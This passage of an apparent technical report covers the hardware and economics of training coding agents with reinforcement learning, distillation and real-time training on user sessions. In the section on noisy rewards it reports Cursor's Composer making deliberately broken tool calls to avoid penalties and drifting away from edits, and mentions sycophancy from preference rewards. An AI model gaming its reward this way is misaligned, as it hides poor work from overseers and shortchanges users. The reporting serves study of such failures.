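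The type of sandbox also affects how long a rollout takes, though less than it affects start-up time. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) compared four types and found that the slowest took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. In rollouts with 150 actions, the totals were much closer, at 42.5 and 23.4 seconds excluding the model's own time. Over a million rollouts, that difference adds up to about 5,300 hours of sandbox time. But a real rollout often lasts many minutes, so the 19-second difference may be only a few percent of it. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes.

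Faster GPUs make these delays a larger share of the running time. In a test of a tool-using model, *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that the model's share fell from about 88% to 77% on a system with a faster GPU.

### Verifiers

Comparing an answer with a known one, as in the multiplication example, takes almost no computing power. Unit tests check whether code behaves as it should, but they need a sandbox and sometimes a lot of CPU time. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. It also runs on CPUs, but someone first has to state the problem in the checker's language.

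A program can't easily score an essay or an explanation. For such tasks, a second model can score the rollout against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This second model needs its own accelerators.

Even unit tests can give inconsistent rewards. Yan and colleagues ran the tests for 500 known correct solutions under different conditions, and the results changed for 15 of them, including 11 when the sandbox had no internet access. Amazon's system therefore checks before training that each task's known solution passes the tests and that the unchanged repository fails them. Two tasks failed this check because the unchanged code passed.

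Judges tend to leave dedicated GPUs mostly idle because a judge has little to do until rollouts finish. When Gao and colleagues set aside four H800s for a 7-billion-parameter judge, average utilization was 7.4%. In another test, they moved the judge to a shared pool that supplied GPUs on demand. Utilization of the judge's GPUs rose from 6% to 88%, and average rollout time fell from 158 to 77 seconds. Much of that speedup probably came from extra hardware, since the move doubled the GPUs available for rollouts from four to eight.

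A serving fleet could take over judging more easily than generation. The judge's weights stay fixed during the run, so the fleet wouldn't need constant updates, and it would have to return only a score rather than the probability of every token. If the company already serves the judge model to users, it wouldn't need to load a second model. The fleet's distance from the rest of the run should matter little, because the largest judging request in Gao and colleagues' tests was 5.2 megabytes.

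### RollArt's division of the work

RollArt, a system by Gao and colleagues, assigns each part of a run to suitable hardware. It puts training on H800s, sandboxes on CPU clusters, and judges in the on-demand pool. It sends rollouts to different GPUs depending on the task.

Which chip generates rollouts faster depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same in total. In FrozenLake, which involves many turns and a lot of prefill, rollouts on the H800s took as little as 53% as long as on the H20s. For math problems, which need the long decodes that favor the H20, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. A fleet of idle H20s would therefore be more useful for math than for coding tasks with dozens of tool calls.

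With a 32-billion-parameter model, RollArt's training steps were 2.05 times as fast as those of an improved synchronous system, 1.35 times as fast as those of a system that trained on the previous step's rollouts, and 1.31 times as fast as with AReaL's method. RollArt used 96 H800s and 32 H20s, which cost about 83% as much as the 128 H800s used by the others. Gao and colleagues built all three comparison systems themselves and gave them the on-demand judges too, so the speedups come from the choice of GPUs and the handling of asynchronous training, not from moving judges elsewhere.

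Alibaba also used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder. The run lasted a week on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five GPUs generating rollouts for every one used for training. Even so, the trainer spent up to 62% of a step waiting for rollouts. Long delays in starting sandboxes affected seven of 60 steps. Keeping copies of the container images closer to the servers raised the success rate for starting sandboxes to above 99.99%.

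### When sandboxes run short

In their run with the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B, Chen and colleagues tried between 96 and 960 rollouts at once, using sandboxes from Modal. At 960, some sandboxes failed to start and others took up to an hour. Running only 96 avoided the failures but made generation inefficient. They traced the problem to resource limits on their Modal account, and after Modal raised the limits, large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably. Modal had given them credits for the experiments, but their explanation is plausible, and Amazon had a similar problem.

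Amazon's researchers first ran their sandboxes on a managed service from the company's cloud division, which by default allowed 1,000 at once. One group of runs later needed up to 1,728 rollouts at once. The service also limited how quickly sandboxes could start and stop, and rollouts timed out when many ended together.

Their own system, Sandman, removed those limits but still depended on services it shared with other jobs. When two runs started together, requests for new sandboxes reached 132 a second, compared with an average of 1.8. In one group of 39 runs, 12 had trouble with the service that approves new containers, and only 69.5% of the group's recorded attempts obtained a sandbox. Sandman now spreads requests over time. It later ran 11,858 sandboxes at once, each with only a tenth of a virtual processor.

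DeepSeek works at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) reports a peak of about 380,000 sandboxes on nearly 160 CPU servers, with 30,000 cores and 250 terabytes of memory in total. That is more than 12 sandboxes per core and about 660 megabytes of memory per sandbox. The sandboxes serve both training and evaluation.

DeepSeek can pack sandbox containers tightly because most are idle while the model writes. About 90% use no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they request. Sharing CPUs too heavily can slow tasks that have time limits, so DeepSeek gives those tasks priority. Memory is harder to share because a container has to keep its files and running programs between commands. Half of the containers last more than 17 minutes, and 1% last more than three hours.

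A run also needs storage for its sandboxes. In one week, DeepSeek's sandboxes used more than 130 terabytes of images and task files, too much for any one server to hold. But in samples from five programming languages, containers read only 4% to 13% of their image data, so DeepSeek loads data as a sandbox needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes this way, compared with more than an hour when the servers downloaded full images first. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) avoids containers and usually needs about 100 megabytes of storage per environment.

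### Processors per GPU

Amazon's settings allow an estimate of how many processors agent training needs. In one set of tests, each run used 16 B200 GPUs and had 128 rollouts in progress. Each sandbox reserved two virtual CPUs, or vCPUs, and 8 GiB of memory:

128 × 2 vCPUs / 16 GPUs = 16 vCPUs per GPU

128 × 8 GiB / 16 GPUs = 64 GiB per GPU

If one vCPU corresponds to one processor thread, a 96-core AMD chip with 192 threads could support 12 GPUs. This estimate excludes the test sandboxes and the processors inside the GPU servers. Memory may also run out before vCPUs do. One Amazon server type had enough vCPUs for 46 such sandboxes but enough memory for only 21.

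Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reports a higher ratio from Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. He said in April that data centers had moved from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and were heading toward equal numbers. His figures cover data centers in general, not just agent training, and Intel benefits from expectations of higher CPU demand.

There is better evidence of a shortage. By May, delivery times for server CPUs had risen from one or two weeks to 8–12 weeks for AMD and up to six months for some Intel models, according to Tech Times. Intel still fell short of demand in the third quarter (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Intel's finance chief expects server supply to stay tight through the first half of 2027 and improve in 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting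 Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push*.

AI agents are only one cause of the CPU shortage. Macao News' *Chinese buyers struggle with long waits for CPUs as demand outstrips supply*, citing Reuters, also lists Intel's manufacturing problems, a shortage of memory chips and the priority that AMD's manufacturer, TSMC, gives to AI chips. It is unclear how much of the demand comes from training agents and how much from running them for customers.

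### Sandboxes for borrowed GPUs

By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek may have about 1,230 free GPUs at night. Amazon's tests had 16 rollouts in progress for each generator GPU, and at that ratio DeepSeek would need about 19,700 sandboxes. With Amazon's full reservations, they would fill roughly 430 servers at 46 sandboxes per server, or 940 at 21 per server. Amazon's whole cluster had 378 servers. At DeepSeek's peak density of about 2,400 sandboxes per server, they would fit on eight or nine. DeepSeek's sandboxes include lighter tasks, so coding rollouts would probably need more servers than that, but the company has room for many more of them.

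Sandboxes cost little compared with the GPUs. Yan and colleagues put sandbox resources at 1.7% to 4.0% of GPU costs. The share is about twice as high for each GPU generating rollouts, because half of the GPUs were training. At that higher share, sandboxes for DeepSeek's spare GPU-hours would cost roughly $700 to $1,600 a day, based on the rental value given earlier, compared with about $300 for the extra electricity. Sandboxes could therefore be a larger expense than electricity when the GPUs are already paid for.

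Too few sandboxes can delay a run even when it has enough GPUs. In one of Amazon's experiments, a shared pool for testing finished code was limited to 32 sandboxes and replaced them slowly. Half of the tests had to wait for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds, and these waits accounted for 13.3% of the trainer's step time. But keeping more sandboxes ready isn't always worthwhile. In another experiment, doing so cut the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds but required 2.46 times as much reserved CPU time, and the effect on training speed was too small to measure reliably.

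Running sandboxes on the CPUs inside idle GPU servers may be unsafe, because the code the model writes is untrusted. DeepSeek keeps its sandboxes on a separate network from its GPU servers, connected by a single controlled path. This separation need not slow rollouts much. In Gao and colleagues' tests, sending data between the sandboxes and the GPUs added an average of 0.02 seconds per call. Even at 0.2 seconds per call, 50 tool calls would add only 10 seconds to a rollout.

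Sandboxes also have to survive when users need the GPUs back. DeepSeek used to run each agent's control program on the GPU machines, so interrupting a training job also stopped that program, and the system had to reconstruct its progress from a log. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program has run alongside the sandboxes on CPU servers. When a job loses its GPUs, DeepSeek pauses the sandboxes, moves much of their memory to storage and resumes them when the job returns.

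More capacity also requires more tasks. Amazon's runs each used between 24 and 88 task images, so with extra GPUs they would soon repeat the same problems. DeepSeek's containers used more than 100,000 sets of task files in one week, and the company has agents build new environments because building them by hand would be impractical. Math problems with known answers avoid most of this work, since they don't need a repository and often don't need a sandbox. A company with spare GPUs but few spare CPUs could therefore use the GPUs for math first.

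## Can synthetic data and ordinary user sessions turn serving into training?

The simplest way to use spare GPUs for math is to have a finished model, called the teacher, write solutions and save them for a later training run. This is a form of distillation, and Patel and AJ described something close to it at their unnamed laboratory. The model that trains on the solutions, called the student, learns to predict each token, much as in pretraining. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still runs on a training cluster.

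Writing the solutions suits idle machines better than generating rollouts does. The teacher's weights never change, so the trainer has no new weights to send and old solutions remain useful. The student learns from the text alone, so the trainer doesn't need the generator's token probabilities, and small numerical differences between the generator and the trainer do little harm. If the fleet already serves the teacher to users, it doesn't need room for a second model. The job can also stop at any moment without losing finished solutions, though it should save unfinished ones too, as with rollouts.

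### Building a dataset

DeepSeek built the best-documented dataset of this kind while training R1. It sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from the model produced by the first stage of reinforcement learning, and kept only the correct ones. A program checked answers where it could, and DeepSeek-V3 compared others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed answers that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 samples on subjects such as writing and translation, some of them reused from V3's training.

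The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, gives the exact total as 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of them in math and code.

Models can also help build the verifier. For 7,655 programming problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, then selected tests that known wrong solutions failed. For tasks that change a database, Upstage reversed the usual order. Its software made the change first, recorded the result, wrote a test for it, and then produced the instruction for the model.

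Developers also remove duplicates, which waste training time. Suppose a teacher writes four solutions to "What is 17 times 23?" and three of them reach 391. If two of those three follow the same steps, the student needs only one of them. Upstage removed exact copies and texts with nearly the same meaning from its pretraining data.

DeepSeek spent about 5,000 H800 GPU-hours creating its fine-tuning data, or 3.4% of the 147,000 it reports for R1-Zero and R1 together. By the earlier estimate, its serving fleet had almost twice as many spare GPU-hours every day as the data required. Creating the data took little compute partly because DeepSeek had already spent the compute to train a good teacher. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the pretraining of the underlying model at about 2.66 million H800-hours.

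### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to train smaller models, including one built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. For comparison, it trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled | DeepSeek-R1 |
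|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The reinforcement learning run used 512 rollouts per step and more than 5 million in total, over six times the number of samples in the distillation dataset. The distilled model still did better on all four tests. This is good evidence that a company with a strong model and spare serving capacity can use offline generation to make a smaller model much more capable.

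The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which was far larger than the student and had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It didn't apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models, but expected it to improve them substantially.

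### Synthetic pretraining text

Models can also write text for pretraining. In rephrasing, for example, a model turns a badly written web page into a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model doesn't need to recall them. A serving machine can do this work in any order and without a sandbox.

Upstage aimed for 60% synthetic text, or about 6 trillion of 10 trillion tokens, in the main pretraining stage of its 250-billion-parameter model. Upstage doesn't break down the synthetic text by method, so the share of rephrased text is unclear. In a test with a 10-billion-parameter model, the new data recipe beat the company's previous one on every group of benchmarks. But Upstage had also changed the quality filters and the mix of subjects, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic text.

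Six trillion tokens is about 1,400 times the size of DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset. At roughly 860,000 finished tokens per GPU-hour, the rate implied by that dataset, generating six trillion would take about 7 million GPU-hours, or nearly two years of DeepSeek's spare capacity. This estimate is probably much too high for rephrasing, because a small model can rewrite a page far faster than a 671-billion-parameter model can work through a hard problem. Still, generating pretraining data could use far more idle capacity than generating a fine-tuning dataset.

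Some output from serving fleets ends up in pretraining data unintentionally. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but it found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages it had collected. Serving machines had generated those answers for users, who then posted them online.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A student trained on its teacher's solutions sees only text that the teacher would write. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it may have no examples of how to continue from there. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores every token. The usual score is:

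reward = log(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

Suppose the student calculates that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, then wrongly adds them to get 381. The student gives "340" a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.95, so the reward is +0.05. The student gives "381" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.02, so the reward is −3.0. In the earlier GRPO example, every token of this wrong answer received the same advantage of −0.58, including the correct steps. On-policy distillation applies nearly all the penalty to the token where the mistake happened.

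This more detailed feedback can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU-hours, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, which has an interest in promoting its own training service, claims in *On-Policy Distillation* to have reproduced the Qwen3 result with that service. Like DeepSeek's, this saving depends on the company already having a good teacher.

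Only the teacher's part is as convenient as offline generation. The student's generator needs regular weight updates, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher scores finished text, which requires only prefill, so a fleet that already serves the teacher could do this work. According to a comparison by the infrastructure company VESSL AI, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used a prefill scoring service for its teachers.

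The amount of data the teacher returns depends on how it scores the tokens. In the lightest and most common method, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher scores only the token the student chose. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), it scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. Upstage uses the teacher's whole vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, but its teachers return only 4,096 intermediate values per position, and the trainer reconstructs all the probabilities from those. The table applies these methods to the earlier example of 512 rollouts of 32,768 tokens each, at four bytes per number.

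| What the teacher returns for each position | Total data | Time on a 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 67 megabytes | 0.05 seconds |
| Probabilities of 16 tokens | 1.1 gigabytes | 0.9 seconds |
| 4,096 intermediate values | 275 gigabytes | 3.7 minutes |
| Probabilities of all 196,608 tokens | 13 terabytes | 2.9 hours |

A distant serving fleet could therefore easily return scores for one token or 16. Upstage, however, kept its twelve teachers on dedicated machines close to the trainer. Each teacher specialized in an area such as math, coding or search, and Upstage combined their abilities in one student. The twelve models, each with 250 billion parameters, wouldn't fit on the GPUs together, so the system held one there at a time and kept the others in ordinary memory. It grouped the student's rollouts by specialist to reduce swaps.

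On-policy distillation can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. Upstage's student needed only one attempt at each prompt because the teacher's scores don't depend on other attempts. GRPO, with groups of 16, would have needed 16 times as many rollouts to cover the same prompts. Upstage says generation was the slowest step, so this saved a lot of time. A serving fleet would have less generation to take over, but the same spare capacity would cover more prompts.

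*Beyond Passive Imitation* extends the method to ordinary pretraining text. The student reads up to 1,024 tokens of a document and writes up to 512 more, which the teacher scores. This doesn't require a verifier or even a question with a right answer, so almost any document can supply prompts. Generators can contribute to a stage of training that otherwise uses only existing text.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

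A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would be only as good as the teacher. To do better, it needs information from another source, such as a verifier that separates the teacher's good answers from its bad ones.

On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on an average single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A student model trained only on the successful attempts could learn to solve some of the problems that R1 solves inconsistently more reliably than R1 does. But it would have no correct solutions to learn from for the other 10%, however good the verifier was.

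DeepSeek's intermediate models provide a rough test of whether a model can match the one that wrote its training data. DeepSeek filtered answers from the model it had after the first stage of reinforcement learning and used them, with other data, to fine-tune V3's base model again. The new model solved 33.2% of hard LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 30.4% for the model that wrote the answers. On medium problems, the new model scored 81.4% and the earlier one 81.8%. A student can apparently match a teacher of the same size this way and perhaps slightly surpass it, though the other data may explain the small gain.

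Reinforcement learning with a verifier can improve a model much further because the model can solve harder problems as it improves. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its run. A fleet could repeat the offline process, using each new student as the next teacher, but it would have to load new weights after every round. With enough rounds, this becomes a slow form of reinforcement learning.

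Like copying, on-policy distillation without a verifier limits the student to what its teachers can do. Upstage deliberately accepted this limit because it only wanted to combine the teachers' existing abilities. It says an additional reward for correct answers would have allowed the student to surpass them. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) explores adding such a reward.

The teacher can also be the student itself with extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, the copy that writes the answer sees only the problem, while the copy that acts as teacher also sees a correct solution. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) tested whether the improvement came from the solution by replacing it with a solved example of a different problem and telling the teacher that the example was not a hint. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters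 still improved on three sets of competition math problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from how a worked example changes the teacher's writing rather than from seeing the correct solution.

A verifier is also least reliable on the hardest problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the teacher is right a quarter of the time, 87% of the accepted answers are correct:

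0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

If the teacher is right only 1% of the time, the share falls to 17%:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

The second dataset would mostly teach the student to make mistakes that the verifier misses. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because they are hard to verify. Checking only the final answer also accepts solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning.

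### Loss of variety

Training on model output can also make a student's answers less varied. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by a common method 90% of the time and by a rare one 10% of the time. If the dataset includes four of its solutions, there is a 66% chance that none of them uses the rare method. This does little damage if the rare method appears in thousands of other problems. But if it is useful only for this problem, the student may never learn it, and later models trained on the student's output may not either. If such losses repeat over several generations, they can lead to model collapse, in which rare facts and styles gradually disappear.

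On-policy distillation can narrow the range of answers in another way. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual objective draws the student toward the teacher's most likely answers. For example, the teacher might use method A 60% of the time and method B 40%, while the student uses B only 1% of the time. The teacher would score B highly, but only in the one attempt in a hundred that used it. A student that never used B would never get that feedback. Upstage found that its student's output became less varied during training but didn't collapse, and considers this narrowing useful for copying what the specialists do best.

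Verification helps keep errors from building up from one generation to the next, because each round has to pass a test independent of the model. It doesn't preserve variety by itself, since a dataset with 1,000 copies of one correct solution would pass every check. Removing duplicates and sampling more answers both help. Sampling 32 solutions instead of four reduces the chance of missing the rare method from 66% to about 3%, and idle machines are well suited to producing the extra samples. For writing or conversation, where a program can't check the answers, developers have less protection against both accumulated errors and lost variety.

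### When a user's session is the rollout

So far, the serving fleet has done training work in addition to answering users. In a more direct arrangement, the answer to a user is also the rollout, so the company doesn't have to generate anything extra or wait for demand to fall. Busy hours are the most useful because they produce the most data.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with Composer, using a method they call real-time reinforcement learning. Cursor first used the method for Tab, its code completion feature.

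Each cycle starts with users working with the current version of Composer. Cursor's software records what users do with the results and converts this into rewards. It collects billions of tokens of interaction, computes an update to all the weights and tests the new version on a set of benchmarks. If the scores haven't fallen significantly, Cursor puts the new version into service. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release four or five new versions a day.

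A single cycle may therefore use about as many tokens as DeepSeek's entire fine-tuning dataset, though Cursor's count may include code and instructions that the model only read. The cycle is also short enough that nearly all the data comes from the version Cursor is about to update, which avoids most of the problems with stale rollouts.

Real sessions show how people respond to the model, which is hard to reproduce artificially. Jackson and colleagues say a computer is much easier to simulate than its user. Real sessions also avoid the need for a fake environment, which Cassano told Sequoia Capital the model can sometimes detect.

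Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. It reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

This is direct evidence from real use that ordinary serving can improve a model. The improvements in the first two measures are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or the margin of error. They also don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes, so the first measure is probably close to what the training was optimizing. It is weaker evidence of general ability than an independent test of coding skill would be.

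### Noisy rewards

A user normally sees one answer to a request, so the company can't compare 16 attempts at the same task the way GRPO does. If the user is unhappy, the answer may have been bad or the task may have been hard. People also change their minds, or keep faulty code because they haven't noticed the fault. Jackson and colleagues describe the objective as noisy and say they need large batches to make progress.

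Detecting a small improvement from user edits takes a lot of traffic. Suppose users normally keep 60% of edits and a new version raises this by 2.28%, to about 61.4%. The company would need about 10,000 edits from each version for that difference to be twice its standard error. A popular coding product can collect those quickly, but a small company might wait weeks, and by then the data would come from an old version of the model.

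Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward system. When the model called a tool incorrectly, Cursor at first discarded the example. Composer then began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. If success earns +1 and failure earns −1, a real attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so training favors a broken call that will be discarded without a penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

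The second problem was harder to spot. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward never pushed the model back toward editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to get away with, because they want to get work done and will object if the model doesn't help. This is plausible for failures that users notice right away, but less so for code that works today but has a security flaw, or for answers that please people without being correct. Patel and AJ attribute the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to reinforcement learning on user preferences. When DeepSeek used a reward model trained to judge helpfulness,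 the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

Composer's users now usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. Each judgment would then be more informative because it would cover a finished piece of work, but there would be fewer judgments, and a five-hour cycle might end before many arrived.

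### Consent and privacy

Synthetic data doesn't have to involve users, but real-time reinforcement learning depends on what they type and what they do next. In a coding product, this data can include a company's private source code.

If users turn off a setting called Privacy Mode, Cursor may use their code, prompts and editing actions to train its models. Martisiute (2026) explains in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* that new users choose whether to turn the setting on when they create an account. She writes that she allowed training by accident, so the choice may not always reflect what a user wants.

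Descriptions of Cursor's terms differ. The *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, also says Cursor may train on this data when Privacy Mode is off. But a machine-written summary on the same site says Cursor excludes users' inputs from training unless they opt in. Cursor's listing in Slack's app directory says only that the company may store "limited usage and code data" to improve its features. Jackson and colleagues don't mention Privacy Mode or say which users' sessions they train on.

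Deleting data is also harder once a model has learned from it. The Slack listing says Cursor honors valid deletion requests by removing a user's data from its systems, including databases and backups. This wouldn't undo the data's effect on the weights, which later versions would inherit. With a new version every few hours, a session could affect the model before the user thought to request deletion.

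Privacy choices can also skew the training data. If large companies turn training off more often than individuals do, the model will learn more from small projects than from the complicated codebases of paying business customers. Cursor is considering versions adapted to particular organizations, which could help but would need each organization's permission.

### Do other developers do the same?

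Other companies use data from their users, but usually with a longer delay. DeepSeek took some of the prompts for its helpfulness reward model from users who had explicitly agreed to share them, then had its own models write new answers, so the rollouts were generated separately from the user sessions. OpenAI's use of preference data, as Patel and AJ describe it, is closer to Cursor's method, but they don't say how quickly the data affected the model.

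Google's terms for its coding tool Antigravity may also allow this kind of training. In a forum thread called *Antigravity data training opt out*, a user quotes terms under which Google records and stores interactions. In another thread, *Data privacy for commercial use*, a user understands the terms to allow training by default on personal plans, but not when customers connect through Google's business services. These are users' interpretations, and permission to train on sessions doesn't show that Google updates a model from them every few hours.

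Cursor has an unusual advantage in this kind of training because it controls the editor, the model and the way updates reach users, and it can see whether users keep an edit. A company that sells its model through another firm's product may see only the text of the conversation. It could still use users' prompts to generate synthetic data overnight, if its customers allowed it.

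## How much capability could the spare capacity buy?

A reinforcement learning run can go only as fast as the slower of its trainer and its generator. If the trainer is waiting for rollouts, adding borrowed serving GPUs speeds up the run until the trainer is fully busy. Beyond that point, more GPUs only lengthen the queue of rollouts to be trained on.

The first of Chen and colleagues' coding runs had 192 generator GPUs but needed about 271 to keep its trainer busy. Adding 79 would raise output from 1.95 to 2.75 rollouts a second, making the run 41% faster. The speedup exceeds the 31% increase in total GPUs because the trainer's GPUs would no longer wait for rollouts. Adding more than 79 would not help unless the trainer also grew. To use the output of all 1,230 GPUs that DeepSeek may have free at night, the run would need about 336 trainer GPUs instead of 64.

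If the 79 GPUs were free for only eight hours a day, the average gain would be 14%.

The share of time a trainer spends waiting gives a quick estimate of the limit:

largest possible speedup = 1 / (1 − share of time spent waiting)

For example, a run whose trainer waits 60% of the time can become at most 2.5 times as fast.

Badly chosen tasks waste borrowed and dedicated GPUs alike. In the GLM-5 run, 55% of the problems were too easy to be useful, so adding 128 spare GPUs without changing the tasks would have wasted the work of about 70 of them. Raising the share of useful problems from 45% to 90% would have doubled the usable output with no new hardware, provided the new problems took no longer to attempt. Tasks can also be too hard. In the Qwen run, the number of problems with no successful attempts jumped after the first training step.

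### Two weeks of DeepSeek's spare GPU-hours

By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's serving fleet had about 9,840 spare GPU-hours a day. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. The total of 142,000 equals about 14 days of the fleet's spare GPU-hours.

Some of those hours went into computing gradients, and R1's 41,000 probably include supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of the total was generation. If generation took 50% to 70% of the total, roughly the range in the synchronous runs described earlier, it would have used 71,000 to 99,000 GPU-hours, or 7 to 10 days of slack.

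Training only at night would spread the run over more days. R1-Zero trained for 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which would have taken 25 nights at eight hours a night on the same GPUs. DeepSeek might have had enough free GPUs for two such runs at once, but using them all for one run wouldn't have made it 2.4 times as fast, because each batch would still have had to wait for its longest rollouts.

R1 and the ordinary V3 model share a base model, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much this amount of compute improved capability.

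| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (share of human competitors beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The gains were largest in math and competitive programming, where a program can check the answers. DeepSeek says it had very little reinforcement learning data for software engineering, which probably explains the smaller gain there. More idle GPUs wouldn't have fixed that shortage. The comparison also includes the effect of fine-tuning. Each R1 answer costs more to serve because the model reasons at length first.

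### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

R1's reinforcement learning used relatively little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.66 million GPU-hours for the base model. Including R1's own training raises the share to about 5%.

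The share has since grown at the leading laboratories, though they publish little about it. Khatri and colleagues cite company announcements of a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord cites a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch video in which Grok 4 appears to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, he guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close. A marketing chart and an outsider's guess are weak evidence, so a share of about half is plausible but unconfirmed.

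There is even less evidence on how companies divide their compute between serving and research. Ord says frontier developers already spend more on deploying their models than they did on training them, but gives no figures. DeepSeek's serving fleet used about 43,500 GPU-hours a day. At that rate, two months of serving took as much GPU time as pretraining V3, and a little over three days took as much as training R1-Zero and R1. The training figures leave out experiments and failed runs, which can take up a large part of a research budget.

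Over three months, DeepSeek's slack would total about 890,000 GPU-hours. That is six times what R1-Zero and R1 took together, but a third of what V3's pretraining took. If DeepSeek trained a model of V3's size and used as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the slack would cover about a third of the reinforcement learning. If generating rollouts took 70% of the reinforcement learning GPU-hours, the slack would cover nearly half of the rollouts.

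### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues measured how a model's score rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off below the ceiling.

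The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The curve had a ceiling of 64.5% on held-out problems and a B of 1.7. A power law, the kind of curve usually fitted to pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% on the same data, which was clearly wrong.

With B at 1.7, the formula gives the capability that the extra rollouts in the earlier example could add. The table assumes the company keeps the run the same length and uses the higher speed for more training steps.

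| Share of eventual gain already made | With 14% more compute | With 41% more | With twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 64% | 76% |
| 75% | 79% | 84% | 91% |
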